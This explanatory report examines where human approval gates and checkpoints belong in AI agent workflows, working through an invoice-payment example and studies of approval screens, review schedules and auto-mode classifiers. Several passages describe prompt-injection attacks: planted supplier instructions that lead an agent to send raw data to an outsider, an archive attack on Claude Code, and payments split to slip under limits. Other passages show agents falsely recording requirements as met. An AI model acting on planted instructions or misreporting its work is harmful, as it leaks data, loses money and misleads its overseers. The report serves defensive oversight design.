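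According to Anthropic's current *permission modes* documentation, Claude Code still asks a person when an action matches a rule that the user wrote to force a prompt, when an organisation requires approval for a connected service, and when the agent has finished a plan. It also goes back to asking after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session. A user can clear many of the blocks by giving permission in the conversation, but has to name the specific danger. "You can force-push" is too vague because it doesn't specify which branch of the code the agent may overwrite. This consent is stricter than clicking "yes" on a prompt, because the user has to know what the agent is about to do.

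Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Another model graded 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode as containing serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. But users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. In *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an engineer at the software company Gusto describes leaving auto mode for work on live systems and checking each call by hand. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even when people review well.

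Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents and found that they tended towards one of two extremes. Some constantly asked users for approval, and others relied on an automatic reviewer that users could not inspect and had little control over.

### What the critics answered

The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) accepted that constant prompts don't keep people safe and that auto mode is better. But he pointed out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wanted more independent evidence that it resists prompt injection. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to try to hijack its newest models in auto mode, and all 720 attempts failed. Willison suggested a different route for an attack. The instructions for a software package could tell the agent to run a second package before testing, and that package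 could steal the user's data even though nothing in the command would look wrong.

Later that month, Willison reported on an attack by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who got Claude Code to unpack an archive and run code that loaded a malicious file from it. Rehberger put the success rate at 80%. In a few runs the agent noticed the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the command. Willison and Rehberger both recommend running agents in a sandbox with no access to passwords or private files and limited access to the network.

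Two research teams also found weaknesses in auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* tested it on requests that left the target or the scope unclear. Auto mode missed far more than Anthropic had reported, largely because it didn't check file edits. In Wu, Chen and colleagues' test, auto mode was one of the six systems that did worse than Caper on hidden destructive code, although they ran it with another company's model as the classifier.

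These are good reasons to limit what an agent can reach, but weaker reasons to bring back the old prompts, because a person who reads the same innocent-looking command is no more likely to spot the hidden code. Information about what the command will do and what has already happened would help either reviewer.

### Harm that builds up across steps

Sometimes even a full description of the next action isn't enough to judge it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reconciles supplier invoices and must send only the summary totals to an outside auditor. Midway, the agent reads a supplier's note containing planted instructions, copies the raw invoice data into a file called report.csv, and asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the auditor as a recipient, the agent may send email, and the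 file name is ordinary. The request is wrong only because the agent put raw invoice data into the file several steps earlier.

The payment run could go wrong in the same way. Suppose the agent is also allowed to update supplier records. It reads the forged invoice and copies the new account number into the supplier's record, which looks routine. Forty calls later, it asks to pay the supplier at the account on file. A careful clerk who checks the number against the record will find that they match. Or suppose the company requires a manager's signature for payments above 10,000 euros, and the agent pays a bill of 12,000 in three parts. Each part is within the limit, and only somebody who sees all three together would object.

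Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better screen helps people notice such problems. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned each to one of four approval screens. Each participant judged 12 requests, half of them harmful, for a total of 960 decisions. In many of the harmful requests, the problem lay in earlier steps.

| Screen | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
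|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the call added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original instruction and a log of all earlier steps added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Every fact on the last screen was also on the third. The last screen quoted the user's restriction, listed the exact file and recipient, and explained the connection just above the buttons: the attachment came from raw invoice rows, so sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. It also highlighted the steps behind that explanation so the reviewer could check them.

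Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, and the evidence that stating the consequence helps further is weaker. When the consequence was stated, the adjusted approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower than with the log, but the 95% interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher, so there may have been no effect. People also decided about five seconds faster. When the harm depended on a chain of several steps, people with either screen approved seven of 30 harmful requests. A single sentence may be too short to explain a long chain.

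In this study, the consequence statements were always correct. A real harness would have to work them out, and when the researchers tested their monitoring software on 120 harmful requests, it identified 107. In the other 13 cases, the clerk might see a well-organised screen that doesn't mention the problem. A wrong statement worded confidently could be worse than none, given how many people in the life-support experiments accepted a wrong diagnosis. To guard against this, the researchers linked each statement to the recorded steps behind it, which the reviewer could open and check. Their design also calls for marking where evidence is missing. These safeguards seem sensible, but the researchers haven't yet tested them with wrong statements.

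### Few prompts, with the consequence on each

The better screens have drawbacks. Compared with the bare prompt, the last one doubled the time per decision and raised false rejections from 8.3% to 14.2%. These drawbacks were worth accepting when half the requests were harmful. If only one in a hundred were harmful and people behaved as they did in the study, the last screen would stop about three more harmful requests per 1,000 than the bare prompt, but it would also reject about 58 more harmless ones and take nearly five more hours. The difference in false rejections comes from only seven decisions, so it could be chance, but the extra time would be hard to avoid. People who see so few harmful requests would also probably stop reading the screen.

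A full screen is therefore practical only if prompts are rare. At 33 seconds each, the clerk would need about seven minutes to approve twelve payments. Approving all 93 tool calls would take 51 minutes, but the clerk has only half an hour.

Each prompt that remains should show the user's original instruction, the exact action and its consequence. For the fraudulent invoice, the screen could quote the request to pay whatever falls due this week, then show the supplier, the amount and the full account number. Below that, it could state that the company has never paid this account and that the number came from an invoice received on Tuesday. It could also show the different account number used for last month's payment beside the new one, so the clerk wouldn't have to remember it or look it up. For the duplicate, the screen could show the two invoices together and state that the company paid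 this supplier the same amount last month.

The harness should take these facts from its own log and the company's records, since an agent that has been misled will give a misleading report of what it did. As with an approved plan, any later change to the account number or the amount should trigger a new prompt. If the harness can't trace where an account number came from, the screen should show that, because a clerk could easily take a blank space to mean nothing was wrong.

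## Checking work part-way and at the end

A clerk who gets a full prompt for each of the twelve payments hasn't looked at the agent's other 81 calls. If the agent misread a due date in one of them, whatever it later did with that date is wrong too. The clerk could look for such errors after every step, at a few checkpoints, or only at the end. Checking every step stops an error before it spreads, but can take as long as doing the job by hand. A single check at the end is quick if everything has gone well, but if an early step was wrong, the clerk has to find it among 93 calls and have the agent repeat most of the run.

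### Confirm, diagnose, correct, redo

Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat this choice as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents on five tasks, such as booking travel and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Most participants handled errors the same way. They checked whether the current state was right and, if it wasn't, went back through the steps to find the first mistake. They then told the agent what to correct and waited while it redid that step and everything after it.

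Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end. One of the agents let people take over at any moment, but six said this kind of control left them unsure when to look.

The model estimates how long all this takes. Suppose a person has confirmed the work up to step $i$ and will next check after step $j$. The expected time from there to the end of the task is

$$T[i,j] = c_j + P_{ij}\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} F_{im}\left(\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} d_k + s_m + \sum_{k=m}^{j} r_k + V(m-1)\right)$$

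The person always spends $c_j$ on the check itself. With probability $P_{ij}$, the agent got every step since the last check right, and the person moves on. $V(j)$ is the expected time for the rest of the task if the person places all later checks as well as possible, so it is the smallest $T[j,k]$ over all possible positions $k$ of the next check. It is zero after the final check.

The sum covers the cases where at least one step is wrong. $F_{im}$ is the probability that step $m$ is the first wrong one. In that case, the person spends $d_k$ inspecting each step up to $m$, spends $s_m$ explaining the correction, and waits $r_k$ for each step the agent has to redo. After that, only the work up to step $m-1$ counts as confirmed, because the agent could get the redone steps wrong again.

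A computer can solve this by starting at the last step and working backwards. It can leave out $s_m$, because the person has to explain each correction no matter when the error is found.

### A five-step example

Zhou and colleagues illustrate the model with a five-step task. The agent has a .7 chance of getting each of the first two steps right, .9 for the third and .85 for each of the last two, so it completes the task correctly about 32% of the time. Confirming, diagnosing a step and redoing a step each take one unit of time.

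The best schedule under the formula is to check after step 2 and again at the end. This is the calculation for the first of those checks, using values of $V$ already worked out for the later steps:

$$T[0,2] = 1 + 0.49 \times 3.22 + 0.30\,(1 + 2 + 7.51) + 0.21\,(2 + 1 + 5.48) \approx 7.51$$

Both steps are right 49% of the time, which leaves 3.22 units of work. Step 1 is wrong 30% of the time, and the person then inspects one step, waits for two and starts again from the beginning. In the remaining 21% of cases, step 1 is right and step 2 is wrong.

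The next table compares three schedules, first with these success rates and then with an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time.

| When the person checks | Expected time, original agent | Expected time, .99 per step |
|---|---|---|
| After every step | 8.96 | 5.15 |
| After step 2 and at the end | 7.51 | 2.23 |
| Only at the end | 9.68 | 1.35 |

(The description of the example in Zhou and colleagues also has a check after step 3, but with these costs the formula gives about 8.0 for that schedule.)

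For the original agent, it is best to check after the two weak steps and let the three stronger ones run. For the better agent, checks before the end are mostly unnecessary. Zhou and colleagues found a similar pattern when they varied the success rate on a 16-step image-editing task. The best schedule was a check after nearly every step when the rate was .70, and a single check at the end when it was .99.

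A longer task needs checks even from a very good agent. At .99 per step, about 61% of 93-step runs would contain at least one error. If errors are rare and all steps are alike, the model implies that the best number of steps between checks is roughly

$$n \approx \sqrt{\frac{2c}{(1-p)(d+r)}}$$

where $p$ is the chance of getting a step right. With all the times equal to one, that means a check about every 10 steps at .99 and every 32 at .999. An agent that makes a tenth as many errors therefore needs checks about a third as often. The times matter as well. If a check took the clerk a minute, while inspecting or redoing a step took five seconds, the interval at .99 would be about 35 steps, or two or three checks in the whole invoice run.

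When some steps are less reliable than others, checks should cluster around the unreliable ones. In one of Zhou and colleagues' simulations, four unreliable steps in the middle of a task got more checks than the steps on either side. A clerk who knows that the agent mishandles credit notes could check its work right after it processes them.

### The test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then compared the model's schedule with a single check at the end. Forty-eight people supervised a simulated agent as it filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. They supervised each kind of task once under each schedule, with an error at the same point both times.

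The intermediate checks cut the average time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds. People spent more time confirming but saved more on diagnosing and redoing. Each check took 38% less time on average, because people only had to consider the latest steps. Of the 48 people, 39 (81%) preferred the intermediate checks and seven preferred checking at the end.

Intermediate checks cut the time by about 29% when the error came early and about 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Every run in the comparison contained an error, but the success rates in the model imply that about a third of such runs would have none. Extra checks can only add time to those runs, so the average saving in practice would probably be smaller than 13.54%. The agent was also far less reliable than a good agent is now, with success rates of 87.5% to 93% per step, so the same people supervising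 a 2026 model on a 16-step task might save no time by checking part-way.

The exact position of the checks may not matter much when the steps are similar. In simulations of the three tasks, the model's schedule was only slightly faster than placing about the right number of checks at random. This helps because few companies know their agent's success rate at each step. They can start with a rough interval between checks and adjust it as they learn how often checks find errors.

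However, people may misjudge how often to check. Many participants thought the shopping task was trivial and wanted few checks, but the agent was most likely to get a step wrong on that task.

### What the model assumes

The model accounts only for time and assumes that the agent can always redo a wrong step. That holds when the clerk has an invoice read again, but not when a payment has gone to a fraudster. On the invoice run, the model therefore applies to the 81 calls that gather information, but not to the decision whether to pause after six payments, which is meant to limit losses rather than save time. Zhou and colleagues leave irreversible harm to future work and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent is.

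The other large assumption is that people recognise an error when they look at it. The test made this fairly easy, with mistakes such as a tomato in place of an onion. If the clerk confirms a state that is wrong, the checkpoint can make things worse, because when a problem shows up later, the clerk will look for its source after the last confirmed step, although it lies before it.

### Errors that raise no alarm

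Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues found in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) that people are much worse at finding an error when nothing points to it. In their experiment, 36 people used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Two of the agent's solutions were correct. Two had a visible failure, meaning they failed the automatic checks and a comment explained the problem. The other two had a silent defect, meaning they passed the checks but broke a written requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions.

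They readily identified the visible failures, as expected when a comment described the problem. They found and fixed the silent defects in only 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the other 43 tasks, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each participant got.

| What the participant did about the silent defect | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
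| Made only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested a specific risk, but not the relevant one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect and misread it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it after a check aimed at the relevant requirement | 26 |
| Fixed it in some other way | 2 |

In one task, the agent wrote a function to add up what each gym member owed, but the function ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Neither rerunning the example nor asking the agent to check its code revealed the error. A participant could expose it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero.

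Five participants produced such evidence and misread it, as the life-support students did when they opened the right gauges but didn't take in the readings. But most failures came earlier, in the 29 tasks where nobody tested any particular requirement. The students had a known set of gauges to follow for each fault, whereas someone reviewing an agent's finished work first has to think of what might be wrong, which takes knowledge of the subject. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. People who often delegated work to agents did no better than those who rarely did.

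The 39% is specific to these six defects. Participants fixed the refund error in 75% of cases, but fixed an error that merged back-to-back gym classes in only 8%. After the first round, they saw how their first three solutions had done, and the share of defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They made extra checks about as often as before but chose them better. Part of the improvement may come from getting used to the study, but it is a hopeful sign that feedback on missed errors can teach reviewers where to look.

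Seeing the agent fail visibly seemed to help only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when the agent had completed a task correctly in between. But in the second life-support experiment, people who saw an early failure kept checking thoroughly through about 20 correct diagnoses. The 11 cases came from only six people, and the tasks varied in difficulty, so the contrast may not mean much. A company still shouldn't rely on a failure its clerk saw last month to keep the clerk alert.

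### Better records of the agent's work

A reviewer who comes back to finished work usually gets a record of the agent's steps, often with screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of whether a better record helps people find errors. Each study used Magentic-UI and had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

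In the first, participants used the existing record, a long list of actions with summaries and screenshots. On a question about annual passes for an aquarium, ten of twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent estimated the youth price because it couldn't find it, and only three of the six participants noticed. One person who ordered a pizza with side dishes believed the log entry that the agent had added three items to the cart, though the cart contained two.

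The second study tried three shorter records of finished tasks. A flowchart showed the agent's process. A text summary linked its statements to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements that a correct answer had to meet, whether the agent had met them, and what it had assumed. Participants identified 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text summary and 65% with the specification. Each format came with different questions, which may explain some of the difference. Participants also took longest with the specification.

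Participants who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable or that they would have done the same. An agent can follow sensible steps and still misread a price, and a flowchart shows the steps more prominently than the price. Yet people also found it hard to judge an answer without knowing how the agent had reached it.

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full record. Clicking a requirement took the reviewer to the relevant step and highlighted the evidence on the screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, half of them wrong, using the old display for four and the new one for four. The effects below are in Hedges' $g$, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

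| Measure | Old display | New display | Hedges' $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to judge a wrong answer, when the person caught the error | 270.8 s | 229.6 s | −0.65 |
| Share of all answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% | 0.18 |
| Confidence (1 to 7) when the person missed the error | 3.64 | 4.82 | 0.85 |

People who caught an error did so about 41 seconds sooner with the new display. Accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and those who missed an error were considerably more confident. With so few participants, all three estimates are imprecise, and even the time estimate is compatible with no effect.

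Accuracy rose slightly because participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the old display and none with the new one. The published averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either display.

The green check marks may explain some of the extra confidence. They came from the agent's own record, so the display showed a requirement as met even when the agent had wrongly reported meeting it. A clerk would face the same problem if a screen ticked "account number verified" because the agent had reported it. As with an action prompt, the harness should compare the account numbers itself.

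Participants also wanted to know what the agent had not done, such as which sources it never opened. A record of actions can't easily show an omission. If the agent paid twelve invoices but overlooked a thirteenth that was due, nothing in the payment log would look odd.

### Watching the agent live

A person who watches the agent as it works doesn't have to reconstruct its actions afterwards. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how well watching the agent protects people on manipulative web pages. They built shopping, video and social media sites that each contained one of 16 dark patterns, designs that push users into choices they might not otherwise make. Examples are a pre-ticked box for sharing personal data and an item slipped into the cart.

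Each of the 22 participants did eight tasks alone and watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent, doing the other eight. They could pause the recording or skip the rest of the task to show that they disagreed. Letting it play counted as approval, so participants had a veto rather than an approval gate.

On 10 of the 16 patterns, people avoided the manipulation more often when watching the agent than when working alone. They avoided it equally often on four and less often on two. Across all 16, the average avoidance rate was 72% when people worked alone and about 85% when they watched the agent. People watching often stopped a task when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. This could protect them from a trick they hadn't identified.

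Some of that improvement came from the agent, though. In an earlier test with nobody watching, Operator avoided 11 of the patterns and stopped to ask the user about the other five. On those 11, people watching it avoided the manipulation at least 91% of the time. On the other five, their rates ranged from 82% for a confusingly worded question down to 25% for a page that made an optional registration look compulsory. Those five were also the hardest for people working alone. Watching the agent raised the average rate on them from 33% to 54%, a bigger gain than on the other 11, but people still fell for the manipulation almost half the time.

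Watching also tended to narrow people's attention to the product or tab the agent had chosen, and several admitted to overlooking the rest of the page. One participant accepted the agent's choice of bin bags, then revisited the site and realised they might be too small. Participants reported noticing no manipulation after 66% of the tasks they watched, compared with 59% of the tasks they did themselves. They also found watching mentally demanding and felt less in control. This may be partly because Tang and colleagues used recordings, so participants couldn't correct the agent and let it continue.

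A clerk who watches the agent live has a chance to stop a payment in time, but would have to follow all 93 calls to catch the one that matters. A scheduled checkpoint is a better use of attention for people who want to do something else in the meantime. Watching makes more sense for a short stretch of unfamiliar work, such as the first time the agent uses a new bank's website.

### Judging the result against the goal

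People seem to review finished work best when they can compare it with something they already know or want. When one of Tang and colleagues' shopping sites added an extra item to the cart, 70% of people working alone avoided buying it, because they knew they wanted only one. Only 20% avoided a trick when doing so required finding information the page had disguised. The successful programmers also compared their work with a result they already knew, by entering a charge and a refund that had to cancel out.

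The clerk would therefore start by comparing what the company owed with what it has paid, and read the 93-step log only if something doesn't match. The clerk would find the duplicate payment by seeing that a supplier received more than it was owed, and the missed payment, which the log wouldn't show, by seeing a due invoice with no payment beside it. The changed account number is harder to catch, because the clerk would still have to compare it with a copy of the supplier's details that the agent couldn't have edited.

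This kind of review shows that something is wrong, but often not why. If the clerk finds a mismatch, someone still has to find the step that caused it before they can tell whether other payments have the same fault. Participants in the 48-person study found this disorienting when they could check only at the end. One said, "I don't know which step to check."

The harness can shorten the search by saving the state of the work at regular points. Zhou and colleagues suggest grouping the steps into larger chunks, so that a person can find the faulty chunk before looking at single steps. If the clerk checks the state half-way through, then half-way through whichever part must contain the error, and keeps halving, they can find the first wrong step among 93 in about seven checks. This works only if the error stays visible in every later state, as a wrong due date in a table does. It would not work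 reliably for an account number that the agent overwrote and later restored.

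## Working out where the sign-off should go for a given task

The right place for a sign-off depends on the task. A clerk who reviews twelve completed payments may learn that the company has lost money but can't get it back, while someone who reviews a finished spreadsheet can still correct it. A company can work out where to put the sign-off in five steps.

1. List the harms the agent could cause.
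2. For each harm, find the stage where it arises and the first stage where a person could see it.
3. Mark the last moment at which somebody can still prevent or undo it.
4. For each possible place between those two points, estimate the detection rate, the false rejections and the review time.
5. Compare the expected loss at each place, and with no gate at all.

The first three steps need no statistics, and they often rule out most of the places.

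### The window for each harm

For the invoice agent, the first three steps might produce this table.

| Harm | Where it arises | First place a person could see it | Last moment to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company pays a bill twice | Analysis: the agent takes a copy for a new bill | Findings that show last month's payment | Just before the transfer |
| A fraudster gets the money | Acquisition: the false account number arrives with the invoice | Findings that show the old account number | Just before the transfer |
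| A due invoice goes unpaid | Analysis: the agent misreads a date | Findings that include the invoices it left out | The due date |
| The agent enters the wrong amount | Action selection | The payment prompt | Just before the transfer |
| The agent emails supplier data to an outsider | Action selection, after it reads planted instructions | The prompt for that email | Just before the email leaves |

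A gate can prevent a harm only during that harm's window, which runs between the moments in the last two columns. To cover every harm with as few gates as possible, the designer finds the window that closes first and puts a gate just before it closes. The designer then crosses off every harm whose window is open at that point and repeats the process with the rest.

On the invoice run, the agent could send the email at any time after it opens the mailbox, so the chance to stop the email may be the first to pass. If the agent has no reason to email outsiders, the company can remove the email tool, which adds no review time. One gate before the transfers then covers the other four harms, if the agent prepares all twelve payments before it sends any. The approval screen also has to show the invoices the agent decided not to pay.

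Some harms happen as soon as the agent acts, so a later review can't prevent them. If a company has promised a supplier never to share their contract with an AI provider, the harm is done once the agent opens the file. The company has to block the agent from opening the file or require a person's approval first.

### What counts as reversible

An action is reversible in practice only if somebody notices the problem in time and the remedy reaches everything the action changed. Suppose the bank can recall a transfer on the day it was made. If nobody looks at the payments until the end of the month, they might as well be irreversible. A rough way to put a cost on such an action is

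$$C = u\,r + (1 - u)\,D$$

where $u$ is the chance that somebody notices and reverses it in time, $r$ is the cost of reversing it, and $D$ is the full damage. If a wrong payment of €1,000 costs €20 to recall and the clerk notices half of them on the day, the average cost is €510.

A remedy may also be incomplete. A backup can restore a deleted file, but if the agent published the file before deleting it, other people may already have copies. Publishing the file therefore counts as irreversible when deciding where to put an approval gate, even though the backup restores the file.

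Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) treat undoing an agent's actions as part of human control in their companion report to the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety. They define an interruptible agent as one that people can safely pause, redirect, stop and reverse. They make whoever controls the environment the agent runs in responsible for reversing its effects. They also cite a Google Cloud proposal to group an agent's actions so that a person can reverse each group as a unit. If the invoice agent had updated forty supplier records, the clerk could then restore them all together instead of searching for the wrong ones.

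Making an action reversible can be better than adding an approval gate, because it leaves more time for review before the action becomes final. If the bank holds payments until five o'clock, the clerk can review them when the afternoon is quiet, with all the evidence available, and the agent doesn't have to wait.

### The expected loss

When the sign-off could go in several places within the window, a company has to weigh the errors each would catch against its drawbacks. The idea goes back to Sheridan and Parasuraman's *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (2000), which considers whether a person or a machine should detect failures. Their criterion requires the rates of misses and false alarms for both, the harm from wrong decisions and the benefit of right ones, and the probability that a failure occurs. By the same reasoning, automating a job is worthwhile only if the benefit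 while the machine works exceeds the loss from a failure multiplied by its probability.

Sheridan and Parasuraman's method can also compare different modes of automation. For a gate at place $g$, one version of the sum is

$$L_g = N \sum_h p_h\,(1 - v_{gh}\,d_g)\,C_h + F_g\,K + T_g\,w$$

Here $N$ is the number of tasks, $p_h$ is the share of tasks that contain error $h$, and $C_h$ is the loss if that error goes through. $v_{gh}$ is the share of those errors that a person at place $g$ could see in time to stop, and $d_g$ is the share of those visible errors that the person detects. $F_g$ is the number of sound tasks the reviewer stops, $K$ is the loss from each such stop, $T_g$ is the total review time in minutes, and $w$ is the value of a minute. With no gate, the only loss comes from the errors.

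Separating $v$ from $d$ matters because they call for different remedies. If reviewers can't see the errors at a gate, the company should move the gate or show more information on the screen, because more careful review won't help. If reviewers miss errors they could have seen, the company needs fewer prompts, better evidence or better training.

### One hundred payments

Suppose the company now has the agent handle one invoice at a time. Each task takes 20 tool calls, the last of which is an irreversible payment. Of 100 tasks, four contain an error that is already visible in the plan, and two more contain an error that arises while the agent carries out the plan. Each error costs €1,000 if it goes through. The clerk's time is worth €30 an hour, and sorting out a wrongly stopped payment takes ten minutes, which costs €5.

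| Place | Errors visible there | Detection rate | Errors caught | Review time | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | None | None | 0 | 0 min | €6,000 |
| Plan, 60 seconds each | 4 | 40% | 1.6 | 100 min | €4,450 |
| Every call, 5 seconds each | 6 | 13.6% | 0.8 | 167 min | €5,270 |
| Payment only, with full evidence, 33 seconds each | 6 | 75.8% | 4.5 | 55 min | €1,550 |

The gate before payment does best by a wide margin. It catches almost three times as many errors as plan approval in about half the time. It also stops about 13 of the 94 sound tasks, but these mistaken stops cost only €67 in total, at €5 each.

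The table leaves out false rejections at the other two places because no comparable figures exist, so those places look slightly better than they should. Small rates add up when a task has many prompts. If the clerk wrongly rejected 1% of harmless calls, about 17 of the 94 sound tasks would have at least one call stopped.

The 13.6% comes from Anthropic's test with planted shell commands, and the 33 seconds, the 75.8% and the false rejections come from Hossain and colleagues' study of approval screens. The 40%, the 60 seconds for a plan and the five seconds for a call are assumptions. Spotting a dangerous command also differs from spotting a duplicate invoice. The table therefore shows how to do the comparison, and a company should replace these rates with its own once it has them.

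The 75.8% is probably too high for the payment gate, because half of the requests in that study were harmful, compared with six in 100 here. But the payment gate would catch more errors than plan approval unless the rate fell to about 27%, and even then it would take half as long as plan approval. Even a perfect reviewer of plans would catch only the four errors visible in the plan.

### When the payment gate loses its lead

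A drop in visibility would matter more. If only half of the errors were visible at payment, the gate would catch 2.3 of the six. That is still better than plan approval, but the gate loses its advantage once fewer than about 35% are visible. Visibility could easily fall below that if the payment prompt didn't show last month's payment or the old account number.

The payment gate can't prevent harm that occurs before it. Suppose the four errors in the plan do their damage early, because the agent follows the plan and sends the invoice to the wrong people for comment. The payment gate can then catch only errors from the other two tasks, or about 1.5, while plan approval still catches 1.6. Each catches errors that the other can't, so the company would probably want both. Together they would catch about 3.1 errors in roughly two and a half hours.

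In the original example, adding plan approval to the payment gate would help less. Plan approval would catch 1.6 errors, but the payment gate would catch most of those anyway, so the gain is about 0.4 errors for 100 minutes of work. At €1,000 an error, that saves about €340 after paying for the clerk's time. But in the experiment by He and colleagues, people who edited sound plans sometimes spoiled them. If the clerk's edits turned even one plan in 300 into a €1,000 mistake, the saving would be gone.

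The size of the payment matters as well. From the same formula, a gate on one action is worth having when

$$C > \frac{w\,t + (1 - p)\,f\,K}{p\,v\,d}$$

where $t$ is the time for one review, $f$ is the false rejection rate, and $p$ is the chance that the action is wrong. With the figures above, the payment gate is worthwhile for any error that would cost more than about €21. If the agent made a hundredth as many errors, the threshold would rise to about €2,200, and to twice that if the clerk also became half as likely to notice them. As agents improve, it makes sense to reserve the gate for larger payments, as long as the harness adds up payments to the same supplier so that the agent can't pay a large bill in small parts.

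Because the formula averages losses, it treats one loss of €1 million as equal to a thousand losses of €1,000, even though the company might survive only the second. Sheridan and Parasuraman discuss criteria other than expected value. One sensible addition is a rule that any action that could ruin the company must either have a person's approval, however rarely the agent gets it wrong, or be one the agent cannot take. The formula also doesn't account for the clerk gradually losing practice at doing the payment run by hand.

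### Rules for typical cases

Few companies will do this calculation for every task, but some kinds of task come out the same way under most plausible figures.

**Reversible work** can usually run without interruption until the agent has a finished result to review. If the agent is tidying a spreadsheet and the harness keeps the old version, an error takes a few minutes to repair, and approval prompts along the way would take more time than they save. But someone has to review the spreadsheet before anybody relies on it, because restoring the old file won't undo a decision the finance director has already made using a wrong total.

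**Irreversible actions** need human approval just before the agent takes them, with the evidence on the approver's screen. If the agent has several to take, it should prepare them all and present them together.

**Unclear goals** call for an earlier sign-off. A payment can be correct in every detail but unwanted, and a clerk who sees only the payment may not notice. If 30 of the 100 tasks, instead of four, contained a misunderstanding visible in the plan, plan approval would catch 12 of them. That would take about eight minutes of review per error caught, compared with more than an hour in the original example. The agent would also waste less work.

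Sign-off is harder to place when the agent reads private data early, because the risk lasts for the rest of the task. Once the agent has read the suppliers' bank details, any later web request or email could leak them, and approval at the end would come too late. The company can require approval before the agent opens the data and again before it sends anything out, but keeping the data away from the agent is more reliable.

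Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, places the sign-off before each monthly run of its payroll agent, according to a case study in IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The human resources director signs an authorisation that specifies which employee records the agent may use, which expenses are allowed and the maximum total transfer. The system blocks anything outside the authorisation. Salaries and account numbers stay in a protected part of the computer, and the agent gets only reference codes and the reasons an item was flagged.

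So the director gives one approval before the agent starts, and hardware enforces it. Splitting up the transfer doesn't evade the ceiling, which applies to the total. But the ceiling wouldn't stop the right sum from going to the wrong account. The agent can't see account numbers, so another part of the system has to check that they haven't changed. The case study describes the design but gives no figures for how many errors it prevents.

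Approving every call is impractical for long tasks. If each of the 100 tasks took 200 calls instead of 20, approving them all would take about 28 hours, while the payment gate would still take 55 minutes. Checkpoints after the agent's least reliable steps can limit how much work an early mistake spoils.

An agent on a long task may also reach its gate at two in the morning. The formula includes the clerk's time but not the delay, which can cost more. The harness should let the agent continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer and hold its requests until morning. If nobody replies, the action should not go ahead. IMDA, Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, recommends denying actions by default when the human supervisor can't be reached.

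### What current guidance asks for

IMDA lists four kinds of actions that may need a person's approval. The first is high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making a final decision in a medical or legal case. The second is irreversible actions, such as permanent deletions, outgoing communications and payments. The third is unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median. The last is actions the user has chosen to reserve for approval, such as purchases above a certain amount.

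The list fits the calculation fairly well. High stakes mean a large $C$, irreversible actions leave no later chance to limit it, and unusual behaviour suggests a higher $p$. The user's own limits account for the same loss hurting some people more than others. But applying the list takes some judgement about size. An agent that sends 300 routine delivery notices a day counts as sending communications, and nobody could usefully approve each one. Based on expected loss, a person would approve the template, or messages to unfamiliar recipients, and the agent would send the rest without approval.

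IMDA also recommends matching the form of approval to the decision. A simple yes or no is enough for access to a database, while a person reviewing a plan may do better to edit it, and a high-risk action can require a written reason. IMDA also advises keeping requests short and avoiding long logs. Designers could misread this as advice to show less evidence, but in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, showing people less evidence led them to approve more harmful requests.

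Bengio and colleagues argue that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. They recommend human decisions at defined points, set by each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity, along with monitoring, batch review and help from other AI systems. They report that Microsoft, responding to a US government consultation, argued for sending people only uncertain or higher-impact actions. Perplexity and Anthropic, responding to the same consultation, both named approval fatigue as a central weakness.

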